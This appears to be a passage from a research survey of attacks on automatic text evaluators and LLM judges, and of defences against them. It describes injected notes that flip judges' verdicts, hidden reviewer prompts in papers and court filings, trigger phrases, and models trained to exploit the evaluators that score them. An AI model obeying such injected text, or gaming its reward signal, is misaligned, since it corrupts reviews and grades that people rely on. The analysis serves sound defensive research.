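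Small models and unprotected prompts still do badly in recent tests. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark whose default model is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, all six kinds of handwritten injection reached their goal in 100% of paper reviews in one set of results, up from 3% without an attack. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), injecting a single sentence into exam essays raised the average mark by 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and no essay gained fewer than two points. The grading prompt contained no warning about instructions in the essays.

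### Judges released in 2026

A simple injection rarely changes the verdicts of the strongest current judges. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) took 300 pairs of answers from two benchmarks and added a note to the worse answer in each pair, telling the evaluator that someone had verified the answer and that it should win. The table shows how many correct verdicts the note reversed, alongside each judge's ordinary accuracy on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is right and the other is wrong. The last four rows are decision models, which return probabilities instead of text.

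| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 84.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6% | 77.3% |
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 0.4% |
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide | 79.7% | 49.0% |

A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of its resistance to the note. Haiku was far less accurate than Jev or Mercury-Decide, but the note affected its verdicts much less. Larger models weren't necessarily more resistant either. In the Kev family of decision models, the note reversed 23% of verdicts at 0.8 billion parameters, 32% at 4 billion and 36% at 9 billion.

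Across the 14 decision models that Subramanian tested, the rate ranged from zero to 49%. Like the learned metric COMET, a decision model takes in text and outputs a number, but it receives its question and the judged text together. An evaluator is therefore exposed to injection when its input contains its instructions, whether or not it replies in words.

The low figures for Claude and GPT-5.6 may depend on the prompt, which told every judge to ignore instructions and claims about grading inside the answers. The experiment can't show how the models would do without that warning. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the note was present, which suggests that it counted the note against the answer rather than ignoring it. That helps when only wrong answers carry a note, as in this experiment, but a judge that reacts this way could also reject a correct answer because someone had added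 a note to it.

The note was also a fixed, handwritten text that nobody had tuned against these judges. That can matter, since learned suffixes had earlier succeeded against Jev where common injected instructions failed. Subramanian's note still reversed many of Jev's verdicts, perhaps because it combined an instruction with a false claim that the answer was correct, which a judge might treat as evidence. When Kev-4B, one of the smaller decision models, scored answers separately, it reversed 25.3% of its correct verdicts after only a claim of correctness was added to the wrong answer.

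In a separate test, adding fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every generative judge that Subramanian tried, even strong ones such as Opus 5.5 with reasoning.

### Hidden prompts in papers and court filings

People have already tried prompt injection on real evaluations. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, examined 18 such preprints and found four types of prompt, from simple requests for praise to detailed evaluation frameworks. Some researchers have defended hidden prompts as traps for reviewers who use AI without permission. Lin rejects this defence because the prompts consistently asked for favourable reviews. A trap could just as well ask the AI to include a harmless code word.

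Hidden prompts are probably more common than the number of known cases, since an author can remove one before publication. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes one preprint with an instruction hidden in a figure, which is missing from the journal version.

In another case, a biomechanics journal published an article in October 2026 that still contained instructions to review it favourably (Jones, *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*, 2026). The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the article in November for breaching editorial policies (Times Higher Education, *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation*, 2026). The article's authors confirmed that they had added the hidden text to a revised version of the manuscript (Tomorrow's Publisher, *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review*, 2026). Guidelines in South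 Korea now ban hidden prompts (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2026).

None of these cases shows that a hidden prompt got a paper accepted. That would require a reviewer to give the manuscript to an AI model, the model to follow the prompt, and an editor to rely on the result. The evidence that models follow hidden prompts comes from simulations. Tomorrow's Publisher summarises one from *JAMA Network Open*, in which hidden instructions raised the scores that three AI systems gave to medical papers. In some conditions, recommendations to accept rose from none to nearly all.

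Courts face the same problem. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) describes a filing with a hidden instruction asking any AI model to side with the person who wrote it. *prompt injection* (Masnick and Moody), a collection of Techdirt posts, quotes an earlier warning from the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel that an AI tool may not be able to tell a court's instructions from those a party has hidden in a brief.

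An author who fears being caught can raise an LLM reviewer's rating without hiding an instruction. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that rewording only a paper's abstract, without changing its scientific content, raised ratings from Gemini 3 Flash by 1.31 points out of 10 and from GPT-5.4 Mini by 0.88. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper. It is hard to tell from ordinary editing.

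## Defences tried on metrics and on judges

A reworded abstract has almost no features that a defence could detect. Most other attacks are easier to spot, at least in principle. The hotel review that fooled BLEURT scores badly on other metrics, an injected instruction looks nothing like a corrected sentence, and a trigger phrase leaves odd words at the end of a summary. Researchers have built defences on each of these differences. Combining evaluators and retraining on bad examples have worked best so far, but most tests used attacks that weren't designed to get past the defence.

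### Combining evaluators

When Yan and colleagues trained their English–German model on BLEURT alone, its output collapsed into hotel reviews and the entropy of the translations dropped to 6.58 bits. Training on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET prevented this, and the entropy stayed at 11.55 bits, the same as for the human references.

The original collapse shows why a second metric helps. Moving to hotel reviews had raised BLEURT by 15% but lowered BERTScore by 107% and COMET by 435%. If BLEURT and one of these metrics have roughly equal weight in a mixture, the reviews lose far more than they gain. The second metric doesn't have to be better than BLEURT, or very different from it in general, as long as it doesn't share this flaw. BERTScore and BLEURT both build on BERT and usually move together, with a correlation of 0.82 even for translation out of English, where BLEURT failed.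 Agreement on ordinary output is therefore a poor guide to whether two metrics share a flaw.

Nobody rated the translations by hand, and entropy is a weak test of success because a model that wrote a different bad translation for each of the 3,003 test sentences would also reach 11.55 bits, the maximum. The mixture of BLEURT and BERTScore gives better evidence, since it clearly raised COMET and UniTE scores although neither COMET nor UniTE was part of the training signal. The mixture of BLEURT and COMET raised both COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%, but COMET was part of that signal and UniTE uses the same encoder as COMET.

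Goto and colleagues combined evaluators to rank finished systems instead of to train one. They used each evaluator to rank ten real grammar correctors and their own four attacks, then averaged the ranks. One version used the metrics SOME, Scribendi and IMPARA. The second added three LLM judges, each with two prompt formats, for a total of nine evaluators. The second version also ranked systems by comparing their outputs sentence by sentence, instead of by total or average score.

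| Entry | Average rank, three metrics | Average rank, nine evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Best real system | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Weakest real system | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Constant sentence (attack on SOME) | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| One-word swap (attack on Scribendi) | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| Neighbouring sentence (attack on IMPARA) | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| Injected instruction (attack on the judges) | 13.3 | 6.0 |

With the evaluators combined, no attack ranked first any more. But with three metrics, the attack on IMPARA still outranked six of the ten real systems, and with nine evaluators, the injected instruction outranked five. Goto and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude that the combination is effective.

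When ranks are averaged over three metrics, an attack that fools only one of them can still beat real systems. The constant sentence came first on SOME and 13th on the other two, for an average rank of 9.0, which beat two real systems and tied with a third. The attack on IMPARA did better because it also came second on SOME, and its only low rank was 12th on Scribendi.

Nine evaluators sound safer, but six of them were LLM judges with the same weakness. The injection came last on all three metrics, first in five of the six judge rankings and seventh in the other:

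$$\frac{3 \times 14 + 5 \times 1 + 7}{9} = 6.0$$

One fix would be to count the six judges as one evaluator. On these figures, that would lower the injection's average rank to 11.0, below every real system. But it would also raise the attack on IMPARA from 10.3 to 7.0, above five real systems, because the judges, which ranked that attack near the bottom, would have less weight.

Ranking each entry by its worst result instead of its average would work better here. With nine evaluators, all four attacks would rank below every real system. However, a single unreliable evaluator could push an honest system far down the ranking, and Goto and colleagues did not test how well such a rule agrees with human rankings.

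Combining evaluators also fails when the attacker or developer targets several of them at once, as Mu and Lim did with their two-part summaries. At WMT 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in most of the automatic rankings after training on learned metrics and LLM judges closely related to those used for the rankings.

### Anchoring the training to human translations

Yan and colleagues also prevented the collapse without a second metric, by continuing ordinary translation training alongside minimum risk training (MRT). They minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

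$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the human translation, summed over its tokens. A model that outputs a hotel review for every source sentence assigns almost no probability to the human translation, so this term becomes very large.

As Yan and colleagues increased the weight of the likelihood term, the losses on the other metrics gradually disappeared. The best results came with $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, where the metrics trained on human ratings rose and the rest held steady. Plain MRT, stopped before the collapse, had raised BLEURT, COMET and UniTE further, but it had lowered BLEU and BERTScore. Adding the likelihood term therefore sacrifices part of the gain on learned metrics. Without human ratings, we cannot tell how much of that lost gain was real improvement.

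This works in translation because every training sentence comes with a human translation. Developers who train a chatbot against an LLM judge often have no model answer to copy, so they commonly penalise the chatbot for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty slows down a collapse but gives no information about what a good answer would be. It should help least against tricks that the starting model already produces fairly often, and Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that these tricks are also more likely to be exploited first.

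### Training the evaluator on bad examples

If a metric misjudges bad translations because its training data contain too few of them, the natural remedy is to add more. Amrhein and Sennrich tried this to correct COMET's weakness with numbers and names. They searched three years of WMT ratings for translations between English and German that contained a number or a name. They made a copy of each one with a random error, such as an extra digit or a missing letter, and gave the copy the original's human score minus a fixed penalty. This added about 61,000 examples to the original 640,000.

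The penalties tested were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the standardised rating scale. Only the largest made COMET react more strongly to several kinds of error in numbers and names than to the same errors in ordinary nouns. Replacing a single digit was an exception. Adding more synthetic examples did not help.

The table shows the results of using the retrained COMET, with the largest penalty, to choose among sampled translations. The figures are F1 scores out of 100 for how well numbers in the translations match those in the source and names match those in the reference.

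| Translation chosen by | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, 2020 version | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET, retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| Beam search, no metric | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |

Amrhein and Sennrich conclude that the retrained metric still can't beat word overlap. This holds for English–German, but for German–English the retrained metric beat chrF++ on numbers and BLEU on names. Retraining is a worthwhile partial fix, and it changed the metric's system-level correlation with human ratings by no more than 0.006 on average.

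Google now regularly includes synthetic examples in the training of its MetricX metrics. *MetricX-23* (Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) found that the metric needed them even to learn to score a perfect copy of the reference above a machine translation. Human ratings alone were not enough, presumably because raters seldom see a machine translation that matches the reference word for word. According to the model's Hugging Face page, the released version used a wider variety of synthetic examples than the one entered at WMT, to handle edge cases such as over-translation.

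*MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) added synthetic examples to both stages of training, and the 2025 version kept a small share of them. The cases listed in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) include translations that add or omit content, fluent translations of some other text, and translations with missing punctuation. Many of these examples have an error score of 25, the worst on the scale the developers used for them.

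MetricX-25 also receives the names of the source and target languages, plus the country if a language has several major dialects. COMET doesn't receive this information, which is one reason it can give a high score to Ukrainian output when the user wanted Russian. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues hoped the addition would help the metric recognise when leaving text untranslated is correct, and judge translations between dialects. They measured the new version's agreement with human ratings, but did not separately test it on degenerate translations or output in the wrong language.

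Retraining worked best on an LLM judge. Zhao and colleagues report that their retrained judges, called Master-RMs, accepted close to 0% of the ten nearly empty responses on every test set. Punctuation alone had fooled GPT-4o on up to 35% of questions. Other models trained to check answers were generally harder to fool than general-purpose LLMs but still accepted some of these responses, so specialised training isn't enough unless it includes examples like them.

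An empty opener is probably much easier to learn to reject than a wrong digit. A judge can detect that a response contains no answer without comparing it with anything, whereas COMET has to detect a wrong digit by comparing sentence vectors that may be almost identical. If so, good results on empty responses don't predict good results on factual errors.

Synthetic examples also protect only against failures that someone has thought of. The "out of stock" mistranslation that MetricX scored as nearly perfect in Kovacs and colleagues' experiment falls outside the obvious categories. The MetricX examples are mostly single sentences, while recent WMT test passages can run to several paragraphs. For judges, the ten responses are a short, fixed list, and a policy in training can search for others.

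### Testing whether two texts imply each other

Chen and Eger (2022) argue in *MENLI* that many metrics fail because they measure similarity. A report of five wounded Ukrainian soldiers in Russia is very similar to one of 50,000 dead Russian soldiers in Ukraine, but would be a terrible translation of it. They propose using natural language inference instead. Inference models read two texts and estimate the probability that the first entails the second (if the first is true, the second must be too), contradicts it, or does neither.

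Let $e(a \to b)$ be the probability that text $a$ entails text $b$. For a hypothesis $h$ and a reference $y$, the score that worked well across most of their translation tests is

$$N(h, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(e(y \to h) + e(h \to y)\big)$$

Entailment matters in both directions. If a translation leaves out a fact, the reference still entails the translation, but the translation no longer entails the reference. If it adds a fact, the reverse happens.

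Chen and Eger tested metrics on pairs of candidate translations. One candidate paraphrased the reference, and the other was almost identical to it but contained an error, such as trade worth $814 billion instead of $100 billion. Nine types of error changed the meaning and three affected only fluency. Random scoring would rank the paraphrase higher half the time. The table gives results for metrics that use a reference, and their correlation with human ratings on standard WMT data.

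| Metric | Accuracy, all errors | Accuracy, errors of meaning | Correlation, single passages | Correlation, whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.9% | 27.2% | 0.380 | 0.757 |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 60.9% | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| COMET | 67.4% | 67.0% | 0.676 | 0.808 |
| BLEURT | 74.8% | 79.8% | 0.708 | 0.807 |
| BARTScore, F score | 78.4% | 77.8% | 0.593 | 0.802 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa | 85.0% | 92.1% | 0.451 | 0.756 |
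| Entailment, DeBERTa | 86.6% | 92.3% | 0.439 | 0.770 |

The entailment models did especially well on names, numbers, pronouns and negation, where most other metrics were weak. They were mostly no better than chance on jumbled words, spelling mistakes and grammatical errors. Their scores also agreed poorly with human ratings of single passages, which depend on style and fluency as well as facts.

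COMET's 67% comes from a deliberately hard test, so it doesn't show how often the metric errs in ordinary use. Chen and Eger point out that leading metrics mostly scored above 95% in a test by Karpinska and colleagues, which compared a translation with a damaged copy of itself. The damaged copy had no advantage in wording, whereas the wrong candidate in Chen and Eger's test nearly always did, which is why BLEU did worse than guessing there.

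An entailment model is more useful as part of a mixture. Chen and Eger rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 and combined them as

$$C = w\,N + (1-w)\,M$$

where $M$ is an existing metric. With $w = 0.2$, BERTScore's accuracy on the hard pairs rose by about 24%, and its correlation with human ratings of single passages rose by about 4%. COMET's correlation improved by only 1.5% and BLEURT's got slightly worse, but both became 10% to 20% more accurate on the hard pairs. Averaged over the translation experiments, weights between 0.2 and 0.3 gave the best compromise.

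Entailment helped more in summarisation, where a weight of 0.8 worked best and improved both accuracy on the hard pairs and agreement with people by about 25% to 30%. On one collection of news summaries, the RoBERTa version alone had a system-level correlation of 0.856 with human ratings, compared with 0.687 for the best of the usual metrics. Chen and Eger suggest that entailment models do less well in translation partly because their training data consist of short, artificial sentences. Versions that compare texts in two languages, without a reference, were weaker still.

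The rescaling sets the lowest score in a batch to 0 and the highest to 1, so a single attacker who submits extreme text could squeeze everyone else's scores on a metric into a narrow range and reduce that metric's influence. Fixing the range in advance would prevent this, and Chen and Eger mention it as an option for practical use.

A larger uncertainty is whether entailment models would resist a search for text they overrate, because Chen and Eger tested only fixed edits. Wallace and colleagues first demonstrated trigger phrases partly on text classifiers, which include entailment models. Chen and Eger also cite research showing that entailment models often rely on superficial cues.

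For an LLM judge, the closest equivalent is to supply a reference answer. This helped GPT-4 Turbo penalise factual errors, but Zhao and colleagues' judges still accepted answers with no content even with a reference. A two-way entailment test should reject such answers, because an opener alone implies none of the facts in the reference, but Chen and Eger's tests did not include them.

### Checking the text before scoring it

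Simple checks can catch some bad output without a neural model. Zouhar and colleagues recommend giving a score of zero, before averaging, to translations that are empty or that a language identifier flags as being in the wrong language. They also recommend computing BLEU or chrF alongside COMET to catch other malformed text.

The first rule noticeably lowers a system's average score when only some of its lines are blank. If the English–German system in the experiment had left 5% of its lines blank, its average COMET-22 score would have dropped by about 0.025 without the rule and 0.042 with it.

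Zouhar and colleagues did not measure how well their recommendations work, but other experiments give some indication. An overlap metric would have exposed Deguchi and colleagues' hub text for English–Japanese and Yan and colleagues' hotel reviews, since both had almost nothing in common with the references. It would not have stopped Jon and Bojar's search, which could copy words from the reference. A good translation in unusual words can also have a low overlap score, so a low score is a better reason to read the output than to reject it. Very short or mixed-language passages give language identifiers little clear evidence.

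Similar checks can't cover everything that might confuse an LLM judge. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an attack on judges that screen text for harmful content, in which a model inserts emojis into its own answers. The emojis break words into unusual tokens, and cheerful ones also make the judge more likely to rate the text harmless. Deleting emojis before judging would be simple, but it would change the meaning and tone of many ordinary messages.

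A more general check is to reject text that a language model finds improbable. Raina and colleagues tested this on their trigger phrases, using the language model Mistral 7B to compute

$$\text{perp}(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\log P(x)$$

for a text $x$ of $|x|$ tokens. (Perplexity is normally the exponential of this quantity, but that doesn't change the order of the texts.) The filter flags any text above a threshold. Half the test texts were clean and half had a trigger phrase attached.

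Their summary measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged texts that contain a phrase) with recall (the share of phrase-containing texts that the filter flags). Precision and recall together also determine how many clean texts the filter flags by mistake, which matters more than F1 to anyone using the filter.

| Phrase learned for | Words | Attacked texts flagged | Clean texts flagged | F1 |
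|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 2 | 99% | 85% | 0.70 |
| Summaries, overall quality | 4 | 81% | 44% | 0.72 |
| Summaries, consistency | 2 | 79% | 46% | 0.71 |
| Summaries, consistency | 4 | 82% | 39% | 0.74 |
| Replies, overall quality | 2 | 79% | 26% | 0.77 |
| Replies, overall quality | 4 | 85% | 23% | 0.82 |
| Replies, continuity | 2 | 84% | 43% | 0.74 |
| Replies, continuity | 4 | 80% | 27% | 0.77 |

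The figures don't support Raina and colleagues' claim that the filter is fairly effective. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67 on this test, so the filter's 0.70 is barely an improvement. (For the two-word continuity phrase they print an F1 of 0.817, but their precision and recall give 0.74.) They also chose each threshold to maximise F1 on the test texts, so these scores are best cases.

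In practice, cheating is presumably much rarer than one text in two. If 10 of 1,000 submissions contained the four-word phrase for replies, on which the filter did best, the filter would flag eight or nine of them, along with about 230 honest submissions. That might be accurate enough for choosing which submissions a person should read, but not for rejecting any automatically.

Fluent attacks get past a perplexity filter. It would probably catch COMET's hub text, a jumble of languages, but not SOME's sentence about mild weather. Repetition also gets past it, because the repeated words that fooled BARTScore are highly predictable. Zheng and colleagues' imitation prompt passed a filter of this kind too, and Raina and colleagues cite work arguing that attackers who know about the filter can adapt to it. An attacker could, for example, penalize improbable words when searching for a trigger phrase.

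Another defence for chatbots is to run the model on several slightly altered copies of an input and combine the results. Raina and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit judges, because small changes to spelling or wording may leave a request's meaning intact but alter the fluency and style that a judge is supposed to rate. Paraphrasing the text before it is judged causes the same problem.

### Comparing pairs and warning the judge

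Raina and colleagues mainly recommend replacing pointwise scoring with pairwise comparison, where their learned phrases did much less damage. This defence suits judges better than metrics such as COMET, which score one translation at a time. It also requires many more prompts. Comparing 16 summaries of an article with one another in both orders takes 240 prompts, whereas scoring them separately takes 16.

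Other results make it harder to recommend pairwise judging in general. Li and colleagues found that it gave only partial protection, Tripathi and colleagues found pairwise judges easier to sway with confident or wordy rewriting, and Zheng and colleagues' null model won most of its pairwise comparisons. Pairwise judging is therefore a reasonable defence against stray trigger phrases but a poor one against polished prose or text that imitates the judge's prompt.

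Developers can also warn the judge not to obey instructions in the text it is rating. Metrics that take no instructions don't need this warning. Subramanian gave every judge such a warning, but the added note still reversed most of Qwen3.5-4B's correct verdicts, though almost none of Claude Opus 5.5's. A warning is not enough for some models, and how much it helped the others is unknown.

Rewording or hiding the prompt gives little protection either. Zheng and colleagues' attack on Llama-3-8B also worked on a template they had not used in their search. The self-praising refusals in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment still worked against several rewrites of the judge's prompt, none of which the policy had trained against.

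## What the papers on attacking judges cited and what they found again

Several attacks on LLM judges closely resemble earlier attacks on learned metrics. The later researchers may have built on the earlier work, reached the same result independently, or adapted an idea from a third field that the earlier researchers had also used. Bibliographies help to tell these cases apart, although a missing citation doesn't prove that a researcher had never heard of a paper. Researchers mostly cited attacks on their own task and omitted attacks on neighbouring ones, and this was about as common in papers on metrics as in papers on judges.

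### The first study of attacks on LLM judges

Raina, Liusie and Gales write in their abstract that no existing work had analysed how vulnerable LLM judges are to manipulation. Later in the paper, they acknowledge some early research on attacking assessment systems and claim only to be the first to attack general-purpose models, such as Llama and GPT, prompted to act as assessors. This narrower claim is fair, since the earlier attacks on metrics and graders did not target prompted LLMs.

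The 2024 paper cites only one piece of the early research, the attack on a grader of spoken English by Raina, Gales and Knill. It describes COMET, BERTScore and UniEval as ways of evaluating text, without mentioning that anyone had attacked them. The bibliography omits Mu and Lim's attack on BERTScore, Yan and colleagues' work on BLEURT, Amrhein and Sennrich's work on COMET, Wallace and colleagues' universal triggers, and the Cambridge group's own 2022 attack on grammar-correction tools. It also omits *Don't take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer* (2020), in which Ding, Riordan and colleagues reported that automatic scorers of short written answers were surprisingly vulnerable to adversarial input. They were worried about students who write irrelevant answers in the hope of partial credit.

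The 2020 grader attack deserved more discussion in the 2024 paper, because their searches are nearly identical. Both add one word at a time, keeping the word that gives the highest average score. The main differences are the evaluator and the vocabulary. The 2020 search tried only 100 preselected words, while the 2024 search used a general list of English words. Raina, Liusie and Gales credit the earlier paper for attacking an assessment system and for using perplexity to detect the attack, but not for the search.

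### Lessons lost within one research group

The group also left behind some of what it had learned about defences. In 2020 it tested four ways of detecting a six-word phrase:

- measuring the perplexity of the whole answer
- checking whether ten versions of the grader disagreed with one another
- running a detector for off-topic answers
- comparing the mark with that of an older grader, which used hand-designed features of the transcript

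The comparison with the older grader worked best, and the off-topic detector worked worst. Adding a short phrase to the end of a relevant answer hardly changes its topic, so the detector had little to pick up.

Raina, Gales and Knill then tested an attacker who knew about the defence. When they searched again for a phrase that would stay below the perplexity filter's threshold, the attack kept 87% of its original gain in the average mark. A phrase designed to get past the comparison with the older grader kept 79%. A stricter threshold would have reduced these gains but also flagged more honest candidates.

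Four years later, Raina, Liusie and Gales tested only the perplexity filter. They warn that attackers might adapt to it, citing a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues, but leave adaptive attacks to future work, although their own group had already measured such an attack on a grader. The group had also argued in 2020 that a false accusation is harmful, because an examiner might reject the candidate or give a mark of zero. It therefore used $F_{0.5}$, a summary measure that puts more weight on precision than on recall. The group's 2024 paper uses F1, which weights them equally and makes a filter with many false alarms look better.

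The 2024 paper also didn't test a second evaluator as a detector, although its results suggest that one might have worked. The phrase that raised FlanT5-xl's overall scores for summaries lowered UniEval's. A large gap between the two evaluators' scores could have served as a warning, much like the gap between the old and new graders in 2020. The lessons of an earlier paper may not carry over to a later one, even when the later paper cites it and shares two of its authors.

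### Null models and injected instructions

Zheng and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that preventing cheating, long a concern in the design of machine-learning leaderboards, remains unexplored for LLM benchmarks. They note that benchmark developers had already corrected for answer length and style to make scores harder to game. But those corrections dealt mainly with unintended biases, which are a different problem from a model that deliberately submits the same worthless answer every time.

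Text evaluation had faced this problem before. Caglayan and colleagues had submitted the same caption for every video in a test set in 2020, and Mu and Lim had submitted a full stop as the summary of every article in 2022. Zheng and colleagues mention neither result in the main text of their paper. They trace their work to adversarial examples for image classifiers, then to attacks on question answering and text classification, and they took the random search for a prefix from research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training). They did know of some research on attacking evaluators of generated text, since their bibliography includes a 2024 paper on it by Chen and colleagues.

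The experiments also have similar designs. Mu and Lim chose broken sentences and strings of symbols so that nobody would have to rate the output by hand. Zheng and colleagues point out that human annotators would never prefer an answer that ignores the question. Both groups concede that their attacks are crude and expect attackers to produce subtler ones.

Shi and colleagues worked in a different tradition, comparing their optimised injections with handwritten prompt injections and with jailbreaks they had adapted to the task. Besides benchmarks, they tried the attack on AI-powered search, tool selection, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge's verdicts serve as the training signal. This had no close precedent in attacks on metrics, but they did confirm an older finding that perplexity filters were not a sufficient defence.

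A later paper, *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is closer to the experiments with minimum risk training. It uses judges' scores as the reward for training a model that writes preambles, short texts given to a second model whose weights stay fixed. The paper presents this as an alternative to editing finished answers until a judge scores them highly. That compares it with other attacks on judges, but the obvious precedents among metrics are the chatbots of Deriu and colleagues and the translation models of Yan and colleagues.

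### Metric researchers missed earlier work too

Mu and Lim claim to have made the first universal, targeted attack on a regression model for language, but the 2020 grader attack by Raina, Gales and Knill appears to contradict them. Raina, Gales and Knill explicitly treat grading as a regression task, use the same phrase for every candidate, and chose that phrase by searching for one to push marks in one direction.

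Only the word "targeted" leaves real room for argument. Mu and Lim count an attack on a metric as successful when bad text scores higher than the output of leading summarisers. The 2020 paper set no such threshold, but its 20-word phrase raised the average mark close to the maximum, which would pass most thresholds. Mu and Lim's narrower claim, that they were the first to treat summary scoring as a regression task and attack it, is safer.

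Mu and Lim came close to finding the earlier paper. They compared summary scoring with automated essay scoring and cited both of Filighera and colleagues' attacks on short-answer graders. But those graders sort answers into categories, so they classed the 2020 attack as an attack on classification and concluded that regression needed more research. They did not cite Raina, Gales and Knill; Ding and colleagues; or Caglayan and colleagues.

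Mu and Lim give earlier work more credit for the general point. They agree with the objection that everyone knew these metrics could be gamed, and they cite 2018 work by Paulus and colleagues, who had trained a summariser on ROUGE and looked closely at what it wrote. Mu and Lim present their own contribution as a system that fools three metrics at once with much worse text.

Yan and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to analyse metrics by how well they guide the training of translation systems. They cite Sai and colleagues' checklists and Amrhein and Sennrich's study of COMET, and explain that in their own approach the bad translations emerge during training, so researchers don't have to think of them in advance. They do not cite Deriu and colleagues, whose chatbots had settled on a single reply a year earlier, or any of the fixed-text results. Their claim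 holds because it is limited to translation and Deriu and colleagues worked on dialogue, but finding a universal translation is much the same discovery as finding a universal reply.

Deguchi and colleagues took their idea from research on hubs. When introducing their COMET attack, they cite Radovanović and colleagues' 2010 paper and a 2025 study that created adversarial hubs for images and audio. They do not discuss the closest precedent in text, a string of symbols that Mu and Lim also found by repeatedly adjusting one string until it scored well against many references. They write that they "first found" hubs in neural metrics, which could mean that they were the first to find them or just that finding them was their first step.

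The same ambiguity occurs in Goto and colleagues, who write that they "first demonstrated" the flaws in four evaluators of grammar correction. They state more clearly that the field had not previously considered adversarial inputs, but that claim is too broad. Three years earlier, Raina, Lu and Gales had asked whether universal attacks work on grammar-correction systems used for assessment. They attacked the systems that make corrections, while Goto and colleagues attacked the metrics that score them, but both papers consider adversarial inputs to grammar-correction technology.

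### Common ancestors

Much of the resemblance between attacks on metrics and attacks on judges comes from shared sources. Mu and Lim; Raina, Liusie and Gales; and Zheng and colleagues all cite a 2018 paper by Alzantot and colleagues, who used a genetic algorithm to find word changes that fool text classifiers. Mu and Lim also cite Wallace and colleagues' universal triggers, as do Zheng and colleagues. Research on image classifiers produced both the idea that a small change to an input can mislead a neural network and the idea of learning an attack on one model and using it on another.

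The search methods look alike because they come from these common sources. Anyone who had read about universal triggers in 2019 could have tried them on a metric or a judge without knowing that someone else had tried them on the other. The search methods used on judges are therefore better described as independent adaptations of the same earlier work than as rediscoveries of the methods used on metrics.

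The shared sources on misclassified images don't cover two findings about text evaluation. A constant output can outrank real text generators, and an evaluator can agree with people on ordinary text and still reward nonsense. Researchers had to discover both by testing evaluators, first metrics and then judges.

The table sets out five lessons for which the record is reasonably clear. It counts automatic graders as metrics.

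| Lesson | First shown on metrics | Shown again on judges | Earlier work cited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short phrase can raise the score of almost any text | Raina, Gales and Knill, 2020 | Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024 | Yes, but no other group's attacks on metrics or graders |
| A phrase learned on one evaluator can work on a similar one | Raina, Gales and Knill, 2020 | Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024 | Not for this lesson, which they credit to research from 2016 on attacking neural networks in general |
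| Effective attacks can get past a perplexity filter | Raina, Gales and Knill, 2020 | Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | Not in the main text, which credits research on defending chatbots |
| A constant output can outrank real systems | Caglayan and colleagues, 2020; Mu and Lim, 2022 | Zheng and colleagues, 2024 | Not in the main text |
| A model can learn to exploit the evaluator that scores it | Deriu and colleagues, 2022; Yan and colleagues, 2023 | *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025 | The abstract refers to earlier attacks on judges |

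The evidence for the second lesson was modest in 2020. The phrase worked on all ten versions of the grader, but these differed only in their random starting points. It worked about half as well on answers to other types of question. The 2024 paper's test on differently built judge models was harder and more useful.

### Did the judge papers ask a different question?

Researchers who attacked judges could reasonably reply that the metric papers didn't answer their question, because an experiment on BLEURT can't show whether someone could manipulate GPT-4 or Llama when it acts as a judge. Later results support them. The three attacks that Goto and colleagues designed for metrics all failed against the LLM judges in their main experiment, so a reader who had assumed that judges shared the metrics' flaws would have expected the wrong result. Jailbreak research was also a sensible place to start,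 because it dealt with the same kind of model as the judges.

This reply works well for particular attacks but less well for lessons about how to test an evaluator, which depend much less on its internals. Whether the evaluator is a grader or an LLM, anyone who proposes a filter should test it against an attacker who knows about the filter. The 2020 paper had shown how to do this.

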